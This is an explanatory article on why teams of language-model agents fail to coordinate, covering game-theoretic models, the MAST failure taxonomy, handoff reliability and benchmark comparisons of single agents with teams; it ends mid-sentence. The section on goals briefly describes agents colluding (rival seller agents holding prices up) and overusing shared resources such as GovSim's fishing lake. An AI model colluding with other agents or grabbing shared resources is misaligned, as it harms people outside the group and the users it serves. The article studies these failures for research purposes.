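# How environment design and communication structure affect coordination failures among AI agents

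## What a coordination failure is, and what it means to change the environment

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that share a task or resources. Since about 2023, developers have built many of these systems from large language models, the programs behind chatbots, to write software, analyse data and debate hard questions. The systems often do badly even when each agent is competent. For example, two coding agents may rewrite the same file and break each other's work, or several agents with a shared budget may spend it all before the slowest has started.

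One response to a coordination failure is to improve the agents, with a better model, more training or clearer instructions. Another is to leave the agents as they are and change their environment: who does which part, who moves first, who can send messages to whom, which records everyone can read, and the price of a scarce resource. Economists, roboticists and designers of distributed computer systems have studied such changes for decades, but most of the experiments with language models date from 2025 and 2026.

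### Agents and their surroundings

An agent is an AI system that observes, chooses an action and carries it out, repeating this over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides agents built on language models into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model does the planning. The harness is ordinary software that turns the model's text into actions, such as running a command, and turns the results back into text for the model to read. The scaffold is further software that gives the model tools, memory and other services. Under the report's definition, a system without the loop of planning, acting and observing is not an agent.

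In older research on multi-agent systems, an agent must also respond to change, take initiative and be social, which means it can reason about other agents' goals, negotiate with them and win their cooperation. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models meet the first two conditions but mostly lack the social one, because developers train them one at a time to answer users. It adds that in most current tools, any cooperation comes from the environment, for example from a program that passes each model the others' output. If this is right, much of the coordination already depends on how people design the environment.

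The environment is everything outside the agents that shapes their interaction, including tasks, resources, order of moves, channels, records, permissions and payoffs. La Malfa and colleagues describe environments by how much each agent can observe, how predictable the results of actions are, how much each state depends on the previous one, whether change is stepwise or continuous, and how freely the agents can modify the environment.

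A coordination failure is an outcome worse for the group than one the same agents could have reached with compatible choices. For example, five agents might fail to prove a theorem because two of them each hold half of the proof and neither shares its half. If the five could not have proved the theorem under any arrangement, the cause is a lack of ability.

### Shared goals, mixed goals and unwanted cooperation

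*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate and by how closely the agents' objectives match.

Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal and still choose incompatible actions. Agents have the same goal in this sense only if they succeed or fail together, so two agents competing for a single prize do not. The standard example is choosing which side of the road to drive on, where either side is safe if everyone chooses it, but a mixture is not. Hammond and colleagues tested a similar case by fine-tuning (training further on special examples) one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both, and each chose an action. The fine-tuned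 pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. This shows that two agents can fail together even when each follows a workable rule. It does not indicate how often such failures happen in practice, because the models are old and the experimenters chose conventions that clash.

They use "conflict" to mean failure among agents whose goals only partly overlap. The term covers any outcome that is not on the Pareto frontier, meaning that some agent could have done better without any other doing worse. This includes wars and lawsuits, as well as social dilemmas, in which each agent gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if everyone makes it. In their small-scale example, an AI assistant books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This is convenient for one user, but if everyone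 has such an assistant, nobody can book. They also report results from GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. Newer models may do better, but an agent that understands the situation more clearly still has an incentive to overfish.

Collusion is cooperation that people outside the group do not want, as when competing sellers hold prices up. By the definition above it is no coordination failure at all, since the agents found compatible choices and profited from them. It belongs in the picture because it limits the remedies. A private channel that helps team-mates avoid duplicate work would also help rival sellers agree on a price, so a designer has to know which of the two groups is going to use it. (One combination is missing from the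 scheme, agents with directly opposed goals that somebody wants to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues leave it out because any gain to one side there is a loss to the other.)

The paper predicts that miscoordination will fade as models get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion could get worse with better models, it argues, because they come from a mismatch between what the agents pursue and what people want from them. This argument, which has not been tested by measurement, suggests that a rule about who goes first may eventually become unnecessary, while a penalty for overuse will still be needed.

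### The environment as a game

To say exactly what an intervention changes, it helps to write the situation down as a Markov game. This is a standard model in which several agents act on a common state, and the next state depends only on the present state and the agents' present actions. With messages and the order of moves listed separately, the game is

$$G = (N, S, \{A_i\}, \{O_i\}, T, \{R_i\}, \{M_i\}, C, \tau)$$

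$N$ is the set of agents, and $S$ is the set of possible states, such as the contents of a code repository. $A_i$ is the set of actions available to agent $i$, and $O_i$ determines what that agent observes of the state. The transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the agents take the joint action $a$ in state $s$. $R_i$ is agent $i$'s reward, and $M_i$ is the set of messages it can send. $C$ is the communication topology, which determines who can send messages to whom, and $\tau$ is the order of moves. A textbook version would include messages, topology and move order in the states, actions and observations instead of listing them separately.

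Each agent follows a policy $\pi_i$, a rule that takes everything the agent has seen so far and returns probabilities for its next action and message. Let $W(\pi, G)$ be the group's result, such as the sum of expected rewards, when agents with policies $\pi$ play game $G$. An environment intervention replaces $G$ with $G'$ and keeps $\pi$ fixed, so its effect is $W(\pi, G') - W(\pi, G)$. An agent intervention replaces $\pi$ with $\pi'$ through training, model choice or instructions, so its effect is $W(\pi', G) - W(\pi, G)$.

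| Part of the game | Kind of intervention | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents $N$ | Adding or removing a decision-maker | One coordinator acts for every user |
| States $S$, including the starting state | Dividing the task | Each coding agent starts with its own folder |
| Actions $A_i$ | Permissions | Only one agent can merge code |
| Observations $O_i$ | Shared records | A notes file lists who is editing what |
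| Transitions $T$ | Locks and quotas | A write to a locked file fails |
| Rewards $R_i$ | Payments and penalties | Each unit above the quota costs a fee |
| Messages $M_i$, network $C$ | Channels | Workers can write only to the coordinator |
| Order $\tau$ | Turns | One agent acts after seeing the other's move |

An agent can behave differently in a new environment while following the same policy. For example, it will do one thing after reading "file locked" and another after a successful write. A language model with frozen weights also keeps the same policy when it learns during a run, because the policy takes the whole history as input. But if a developer retrains the agents inside the new environment, both $\pi$ and $G$ change, and nobody can attribute the improvement to the environment alone.

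*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar structure as a diagram, with nodes for decisions, chance events and payoffs and arrows for who knows what, and uses it to explain why agents need outside help. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own expected payoff by changing its policy alone. Many games have several equilibria. Without guidance, each agent's best decision depends on the other's decision rule, and agents that search separately may settle on policies from different equilibria. A central signal to every agent can resolve this circular dependence, and so can the paper's own method, a learned module that steers a single agent while the others adjust to it. In the terms used above, the central signal is a change of environment because it alters what every agent observes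 and often their payoffs, while the steering module is a change to one agent.

An instruction that describes a new rule can blur the line between changing the environment and changing the agent. Suppose a designer adds one sentence to every agent's prompt: "Catching more than ten fish costs a fine of 2." If no program deducts the fine, $T$ and $R_i$ stay the same and only the prompt has changed, so this is an agent intervention. But La Malfa and colleagues point out that the prompt usually stands in for a language model's whole environment, so even a real fine has to appear there as text before the model can respond to it. An experimenter can separate the effects of the announcement and the fine by also testing each without the other. If the announcement alone works as well as the enforced rule, the effect came from the wording. Many experiments on rules for language-model agents change both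 at once.

### A worked example: the stag hunt

Two hunters each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to hunt stag or hare. A stag takes two hunters and a hare takes one. Each hunter's payoff is:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 3 | 3 |

Both hunters would most like to catch the stag. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, but so is both hunting hare, because a hunter who switches to stag alone gets 0 instead of 3. A hunter's best choice depends on $p$, the probability it assigns to the other hunting stag. Hunting stag yields $4p$ on average and hunting hare yields 3, so stag is the better choice only if $p > 3/4$. If each hunter thinks the other is 60% likely to hunt stag, both will hunt hare and get a total of 6, when they could have gotten 8.

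If we change one entry so that a lone stag hunter gets 2, the expected payoff from hunting stag becomes $4p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 2p$, which exceeds 3 when $p > 1/2$. The hunters still have the same 60% estimate and still choose the option with the higher expected payoff, but stag now gives them 3.2, so both choose it. Nobody has to provide the 2 when this works, because neither hunts alone.

For a general payment $s$, the threshold is $(3-s)/(4-s)$, which reaches zero only at $s = 3$. With any smaller payment, both hunting hare remains an equilibrium, and hunters who each think the other's chance of hunting stag is below the threshold will keep hunting hare.

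A payment that is too small can change the hunters' behaviour a lot without increasing their total catch. Suppose their estimates of $p$ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Before the payment, each hunts stag with probability 1/4, so they hunt it together in 1 case out of 16. With the payment, each hunts stag with probability 1/2, and they hunt it together in 1 case out of 4, four times as often. But cases in which one hunter hunts stag alone also become more common, rising from 6 in 16 to 8 in 16. As a result, the expected total catch, leaving out the payment, is exactly 5 both before and after. A payment of 2.5 would raise it to about 5.6, and a payment of 3 would raise it to the full 8.

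Changing the order of moves works here without any payment. If one hunter goes first and the other can see the choice, the second will respond to stag by also hunting stag, because a payoff of 4 is better than 3. If the first hunter can foresee this, it hunts stag.

The stag hunt is close to the border between miscoordination and conflict. Both players rank hunting stag together first, but their preferences are not identical, because a player who hunts stag alone goes hungry while the other eats hare. In a pure social dilemma, the selfish choice has a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so a designer cannot get cooperation by lowering the confidence each player needs that the other will cooperate. The designer must change the payoffs so that the selfish choice is no longer always better, or restrict the actions players can take.

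### How to measure failure

The most direct measure is the share of the best achievable outcome, $W(\pi, G)/W^*(G)$, where $W^*$ is the highest total that any set of policies could reach in that game. Two hare hunters score 6/8, or 75%, and a mismatched pair scores 3/8. The measure requires a known optimum, which researchers have for small games but seldom for software projects. It can also mislead when an intervention changes rewards. In the example above, counting the payments to lone hunters as part of the catch would show a rise from 5 to 6, even though the hunters brought home no more meat. In mixed-motive settings, the total also doesn't show how the outcome is divided, so it can be high even when one agent takes nearly all the fish.

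When nobody knows the optimum, researchers often compare the team with a single agent of the same model that does the whole job. The difference indicates how much working as a group helped or hurt. Language-model teams have a mixed record by this standard. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) notes that their gains over single-agent systems on popular benchmarks are often minimal. The comparison is fair only if both sides get similar amounts of computing and time. It is also of little use when the designer has to use several agents, for example because they belong to different people. And a team that beats the single agent may still do far worse than it could have.

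For shared resources, one measure is the deadlock rate, the share of runs that end with every agent waiting for another and none able to proceed. This measure misses runs in which agents stay active but make no progress. For example, La Malfa and colleagues note that in Camel, an early framework that pairs two language models, the models could get stuck in endless exchanges of messages. Counting runs without progress as well would catch these cases.

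All of these are averages over repeated runs. The same model can respond differently to the same input, even at settings meant to remove randomness, so one good or bad run is weak evidence about a design.

### The MAST catalogue and the question of causes

Scores measure how badly a team did but don't show what went wrong, so researchers also read traces, the full written records of runs. The best-known attempt to classify failures this way is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) by Cemri and colleagues. They began by closely analyzing 150 traces with expert human annotators and arrived at 14 failure modes in three groups. The first group covers flaws in the system's design, with modes such as repeating a finished step or losing the conversation history. The second covers misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input or failing to ask for clarification. The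 third covers weak checking of the result.

Three people independently labelled the same 15 traces to test whether different readers understood the labels the same way. Their agreement was high for this small sample, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A language model then labelled the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, with a kappa of 0.77. The catalogue's large numbers therefore come from a model's labels, using categories that people applied consistently to only 15 traces.

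Misalignment between agents made up 37% of the failures, according to the figure La Malfa and colleagues cite from this work. Much of what goes wrong in a team of agents is therefore not a coordination failure in the sense defined above. For example, an agent working alone can also repeat a step or skip a check.

The categories also depend on which systems the researchers examined. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in each MAST system shared an orchestrator (a program or agent that directs the rest) and a workspace. When each agent keeps its own private context, step repetition, lost history and conversation resets have no equivalent, and failures appear that MAST does not list. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match three failed forecasts to MAST modes, but one, in which the agents had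 drifted to a midpoint, did not fit any mode cleanly.

Inferring causes from labels is harder still. A list of errors in failed runs doesn't show how common the same errors are in successful ones. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, checked this for debates, in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise. They built their own taxonomy from 3,211 failed debates, then had 500 successful ones labelled by a procedure that hid the outcome. At least one error appeared in 91.2% of the successful debates, and reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to both successful and failed runs and found that some failure modes were common in both. With Gemini 3 Flash, step repetition occurred in 71% of failed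 traces and 59% of successful ones. Incorrect verification differed much more, occurring in 66% of failed traces and 14% of successful ones.

A label that separates failed runs from successful ones may still only redescribe the failure. Pitre and colleagues found persistent wrong framing in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones, but a debate that keeps a wrong framing to the end will usually end in a wrong answer, so the label restates much of the outcome. Incorrect verification has the same problem, since a wrong final result has by definition passed whatever check there was. The labels can also depend on which model is judging, since in *MAESTRO* (2026) models given identical inputs and definitions could disagree about why a run had failed.

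Measuring the effect of a design choice requires changing it while keeping everything else the same. Pitre and colleagues did this by giving the same questions to configurations that differed in one factor. Changing the agents' environment by letting them retrieve documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and a hierarchy made agents switch back and forth between answers less but did not reduce failures overall. The agents were open-weight models, some of them quite small, and the tasks were debates with no shared files or scarce resources, so the sizes of these effects may differ for other kinds of teams.

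The catalogue alone can be badly misleading. Across all debates, retrieval made premature consensus rarer. But among failed debates, the systems with tools had a higher proportion of consensus errors, such as agreeing too early, because retrieval had removed so many failures of other kinds. Someone who read only the failures would wrongly conclude that tools make agents agree too soon. Cemri and colleagues' own trials contain a milder case. When they changed the prompts and the communication topology in AG2, a framework for conversations among agents, the counts of failure labels and the accuracy of the answers diverged.

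## Dividing the task among agents

Dividing a job among agents can save time and leave each agent with less material to keep track of. But the agents then have to pass results to one another, and they can lose or distort information when they do. Whether dividing the job helps depends largely on how its parts rely on each other.

### Independent, sequential and interdependent parts

Parts of a job are independent if an agent can finish each one without the results of the others, as when it reads the annual reports of twelve companies. Parts are sequential if each needs the result of the one before. For example, to find the birthplace of a film's director, an agent must first identify the film, then the director. Parts are interdependent if work on one changes what counts as a good result for another. If one agent books rooms for a conference and another sets the timetable, a change to either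 the bookings or the timetable can make the other wrong.

Suppose a job has twelve parts that take an hour each. Four agents can finish it in three hours if the parts are independent. If the parts are sequential, the job takes twelve hours however many agents there are, because only one can work at a time. In general, $n$ equally fast agents need at least $\max(W/n, L)$ hours, where $W$ is the total work in hours and $L$ is the number of hours in the longest chain of parts that must follow one another. When parts are interdependent, $W$ can also grow, because a change by one agent can force another to redo finished work.

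Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MAC-Bench*, represent these relations as a graph of subtasks. An arrow means that one subtask needs another's output, and an undirected link means that two subtasks change a shared resource in ways that affect each other. They examined 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks that developers often use to test agent teams. The work was entirely or mostly serial in 98% of the tasks from GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, and 98% of those from SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software. The share was 74% for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line jobs, where they could confirm interdependent parts in 22% of tasks. A team may therefore fail to beat a single agent on GAIA or SWE-bench because the tasks contain little work that can be divided.

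### The arithmetic of handoffs

Consider a sequential job with ten handoffs between agents, each of which preserves everything that matters with probability 0.95. If the job succeeds only when all ten do, its chance of success is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

The job fails about 40% of the time, even though each handoff looks reliable. For the whole chain to succeed 95% of the time, each handoff would have to be about 99.5% reliable.

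Multiplying the probabilities assumes that a failure at one handoff doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. The whole chain succeeds 95% of the time if failures always occur in the same runs, perhaps because some jobs are hard to describe, but only 50% of the time if no two failures ever occur in the same run. Agents that share a model may well fail together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a writers' workshop in which several agents, free to write about anything, gave their first stories the same title.

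The calculation also assumes that nobody notices and repairs a loss. Suppose a check after each handoff catches every failure and the sender gets one more try, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability $1 - 0.05^2 = 0.9975$, and the whole chain succeeds about 97.5% of the time, using 10.5 handoffs on average. If the only check comes at the end and a failure restarts the whole chain once, the chance of success is about 84% and the average number of handoffs is 14. So frequent checks can improve reliability and reduce the total work, provided that each check takes little work.

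Real checks miss some failures. If each check catches 80% of failures, a step succeeds with probability $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.988$, and the chain succeeds 89% of the time. A checker that runs on the same model as the sender may miss the same errors, which would lower the catch rate further.

An agent that works alone has no handoffs, but it can still overlook facts it read earlier. If it keeps track of the relevant facts with probability 0.99 at each of ten steps, it succeeds 90% of the time. At 0.94, it succeeds 54% of the time, which is worse than the unchecked team. Whether a single agent does better than a team therefore depends on how well it uses its context.

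### One agent and a team with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, turn the point about handoffs into a general argument. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $C$ everything a single agent can see, and $M$ the messages that a team produces from $C$. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, implies that

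$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Put more simply, a single agent could always write the team's messages to itself and answer from those, so an ideal single agent does at least as well. But the theorem assumes perfect use of $C$. A real model can lose track of relevant facts in a long or noisy text, and a team that filters the text may then do better.

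To test this, Tran and Kiela gave four models questions that require several linked facts, taken from two collections called FRAMES and MuSiQue. They limited thinking tokens, the word fragments a model writes while reasoning and before answering. The single agent could use the whole budget, while each team had to share it. The five team designs were a sequence of workers, parallel workers on separate subtasks, parallel workers with different roles, a debate between two agents, and an ensemble whose members answered separately before a judge chose one answer. Average accuracy across the models and collections, in percent, was:

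| Thinking-token limit | Single agent | Sequence | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With a limit of 100 tokens, the models hardly reason, and most of the teams outscore the single agent. At 1,000, the single agent leads every team by at least three points. At 10,000, three of the teams have almost caught up, but the sequence, in which each worker builds on the previous worker's message, is still four points behind. There are exceptions among individual models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, where debate outscores the standard single agent at every limit from 500 tokens up.

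Tran and Kiela also deliberately damaged the input, using one model, Qwen3-30B, with a limit of 1,000 tokens. The single agent did better than the sequential team when they replaced 30% of the input tokens with a mask symbol or random tokens, but the team did better when they replaced 70%. Removing tokens or adding irrelevant sentences did not produce the same reversal at the heaviest levels. Tran and Kiela suggest that separate steps help a model filter out misleading material. The result supports the exception that their theory allows, but it comes from one fairly small model, one team design and extreme damage to the text.

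The budget in these experiments was an upper limit, so the single agent and the team did not do equal amounts of thinking. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 220 to 290 tokens of visible reasoning as a single agent and 480 to 570 as a sequential team. The single agent still did better on MuSiQue. It correctly answered 124 questions that the team missed, while the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent missed. Tran and Kiela note that their count of Gemini's thinking is approximate, and they tested only text questions without tools. A team may have more to gain when its members can search different places at the same time.

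### Gains and losses on six kinds of work

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with tools on six benchmarks. The current version reports 260 configurations, each a combination of a benchmark, a model and an architecture. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

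The study compared a single agent with four team designs, which usually had three workers. Independent workers could not communicate, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralized teams, an orchestrator assigned work and checked the results. In decentralized teams, workers debated as equals for three rounds. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and also allowed some messages between workers. The designs differ in both how they divide the work and who can message whom, so comparing the results of two designs does not isolate the effect of either factor.

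Kim and colleagues kept the tools and task prompts the same. They say they also matched the maximum total number of iterations (rounds of reasoning and acting) and the number of reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per trial. The match seems looser than they describe, because their listed settings allow a single agent 10 iterations but three debating agents up to 27 in total. Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, independent teams 11.4, decentralized teams 26.1, centralized teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Hybrid teams succeeded almost as often as single agents but had one-fifth as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that they used nearly five times as many tokens. Since extra computation normally helps, the mismatch makes the teams' losses to single agents more convincing and their gains less convincing.

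The table shows the average success rate of single agents, followed by the relative change for the worst and best team designs.

| Benchmark | Work | Single agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% (independent) | +80.8% (centralized) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% (independent) | +9.2% (decentralized) |
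| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% (independent) | +5.6% (decentralized) |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line jobs | 34.4% | −19.2% (centralized) | +1.7% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% (independent) | −2.1% (hybrid) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% (independent) | −39.1% (hybrid) |

Across all the benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%, so the choice of task mattered far more than whether agents worked in a team. The results for software repair and command-line jobs are less certain than the others because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

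Traces from the two extreme cases suggest why they differ. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while a second searched company filings and a third studied the effect on operations, and an orchestrator then combined their findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent could make a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. The centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had useful work. The loss came from dividing the job unnecessarily, and an orchestrator free to leave it whole might have avoided much of that loss.

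### How errors grew

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams, 7.8 in decentralized ones, 5.1 in hybrid ones and 4.4 in centralized ones, relative to a single agent. These factors are estimates, based on the tokens in the traces, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, so they do not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

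Kim and colleagues put the growth in errors at about 1.1 to 1.3 times at the level of whole tasks. The paper's average success rates imply a smaller effect for most designs. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks and independent teams on 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18. The other three designs failed between 0.98 and 1.03 times as often as single agents.

The types of error are consistent with the idea that checks between steps help. Agents left out facts they had already established in 24.1% of cases in independent teams and 8.3% in centralized teams, where the orchestrator reviewed the workers' output. Single agents did so in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases. But misread messages, conflicting assignments and similar failures were more common in more elaborate arrangements, occurring in 12.4% of hybrid cases compared with 1.8% of centralized ones.

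### How well the results predict new cases

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model with 20 parameters to predict success from the task, the team design and the language model's capability. It explains about 37% of the variation in success across configurations left out of the fitting. A simpler version that uses only capability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. The measures of coordination therefore add very little to the prediction, perhaps because each has only one value per architecture.

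The full model was better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. It identified the best architecture for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice, but it predicted success rates poorly on a benchmark left out of the fitting. Kim and colleagues also tested it on web research with three newer language models, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3.0. It selected the hybrid design for all three, but a centralized or decentralized team did best each time.

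The paper's best-known rule is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The rule correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each combination was tested on only 20 tasks. The evidence for the threshold is weaker than this result suggests. It depends on an interaction between the number of agents and the single agent's score, which is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarities among results from the same benchmark ($p = 0.105$). The term that remains significant shows that all designs tend to score higher where a single agent scores higher, but not that adding agents helps less there.

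Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They compared one agent with a team of an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, an agent with sole access to the database, and a policy adviser. Another language model played the customer. In 13 valid combinations of model and type of service, the team did worse in 12 and tied in one. The average loss in the main analysis was 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 44). In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. When Yang and Shi removed the team's token limit in these cases, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times the single agent's median number of tokens.

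A flawed handoff probably explains part of this loss. The orchestrator planned without seeing the exact format of the database tools. When told to change records, the database agent followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not rerun the full experiment. With a different simulated customer, the single tie became a 10-point gain for the team. The experiment shows that the 45% rule can fail for a plausible design, but a team with better handoffs might do better.

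They also point out that teams can seem most useful to weak agents even when no such relationship exists. A team's gain is its score minus the single agent's score, so when the single agent scores low by chance, it looks weaker and the team's gain looks larger.

The best number of agents is also hard to predict. In Kim and colleagues' tests, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. For building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. Total token use can rise even when use per agent falls. For example, if five agents each use 30% of the tokens a single agent would have used, they use 50% more in total.

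### Independent work: Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities

Searching software for security flaws divides into nearly independent parts, because if one agent misses a flaw, the others' work is not spoiled. Anthropic compared two ways of dividing such a search among agents running its Claude Mythos Preview model. In the first, each agent searched a fixed section of code and did not communicate with the others. In the second, 45 agents received the same instructions, chose where to look in 15 open-source projects, and shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each finding was valid and new.

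The 45 agents with a forum found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 per million, and the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3.2 per million. Roughly half of the 266 were outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the separate agents. When it counted only findings in those directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable per token.

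The comparison is still rough. Half of 266 findings over 27 million tokens is about 4.9 per million, somewhat more than the separate agents' 3.2. The 45 agents spent some of those tokens searching elsewhere, but they also ran for longer and had reviewers. The two methods shared only 12 findings, so the larger group missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Fixed assignments made agents examine places that the larger group had passed over.

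The agents with a forum also built tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such coordination to be the better approach in the future. The experiment cannot show how much the forum contributed, because only the agents with a forum were free to search anywhere. A third group of 45 agents with the same freedom but no forum would separate the two effects.

### Interdependent work: MAC-Bench

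Chen and colleagues built MAC-Bench to test jobs whose parts affect each other, such as organizing bookings and calendars or developing connected pieces of software. Each of its 48 test tasks has 3 to 10 substantial parts. In 47 of them, an agent has to combine several earlier results, and 38 involve a shared resource or a record that changes as the job proceeds. Reference solutions pass every task, so all of them can be completed.

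They compared a single agent with four existing team systems, using two language models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek-Flash, with extended thinking turned off. On any given task, every system had the same total token limit and two hours to finish. No system completed more than 3 of the 48 tasks (6.25%). The best team, Meta-Team, achieved 22.6% of the goals within tasks using GPT-6 Luna and 23.9% using DeepSeek-Flash, compared with 17.7% and 21.9% for the single agent. The other three teams achieved less than 10%. The single agent completed three tasks with DeepSeek-Flash and two with GPT-6 Luna, while Meta-Team completed two with DeepSeek-Flash and three with GPT-6 Luna. Each system attempted each task only once, so we can learn little from these small differences.

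The Meta-Team method also adapts the team on practice tasks before the test, an advantage the single agent lacked. The team's slightly higher progress may therefore reflect practice as much as division of labour.

Chen and colleagues checked whether Meta-Team's results on nine business tasks satisfied the dependencies between parts. On average, the results satisfied 35.6% of the dependencies and were inconsistent for 8.9%. For the other 55.6%, at least one necessary result was missing. So the team failed to produce something another part needed more often than it produced results that conflicted. The sample is small, with only 14 dependencies.

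Parts of a task can look correct separately and still fail together. In a task about a market, workers in another team, AOrchestra, produced stall allocations and inspection records that were each internally consistent, but 39 of the 48 inspections disagreed with the allocations. In a task about training volunteers, different Meta-Team workers handled the bookings and the calendar, and a correction only reduced the mismatched dates from eleven to six. In a software task, one agent wrote a command that relied on a component the other agent never built, a familiar problem in teams that edit one repository.

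The single agent also left nearly all the tasks unfinished, so much of the difficulty lay in the tasks themselves. The low scores alone do not show that coordination failed.

### What an experimenter must hold constant

An experimenter has to rule out the effect of extra computing before crediting a gain to the way a team divides its work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies that compared teams with single agents. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single agent that answered once. In 53 of these, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could produce several answers and combine them, usually by majority vote. For example, in results from Choi and colleagues (2025), a debate among five agents was right 71.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for a single answer and 74.7% for a majority vote over five separate answers.

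Even a vote of five may be too weak a comparison, because agents in a debate also spend tokens reading each other's messages. Suppose $K$ agents answer over $T$ rounds and, from the second round on, each reads the others' previous messages. If $r$ is the share of an ordinary answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads, the debate costs as much as

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

separate answers. For five agents, two rounds and $r = 1/2$, this comes to 20 answers, so the fair opponent is a vote of twenty.

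No experiment can equalize every resource at once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of separate answers, and tool calls. The experimenter should choose which of these to match before seeing the results. An experiment shows that a team did better than a particular single-agent method only if the single agent had at least as much of the chosen resources. It shows that the team brought no gain if a single agent did as well with no more of them.

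Whether a comparison matches the total tokens each system uses or only the tokens it writes can decide the outcome. In a pilot by Yang and Shi, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. If they had matched total tokens, the team would have used most of its allowance reading the same material several times, so they matched the tokens written. That is reasonable for comparing how much reasoning the systems did, but a customer who pays for every token still pays for the repeated reading.

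To isolate the effect of dividing the work, a comparison must also keep the model, its instructions, the available information, the tools and any practice the same. The area agents may search must stay the same too, as Anthropic's experiment shows. Giving each agent a new role description changes its instructions, so a single agent should get equivalent guidance.

Even a fair comparison on one task cannot show that the structure of the task caused the result. For that, the experimenter needs two versions of a job that differ only in their dependencies, and has to run both the team and the single agent on each. If $W$ is the success rate, the effect of making the job divisible is

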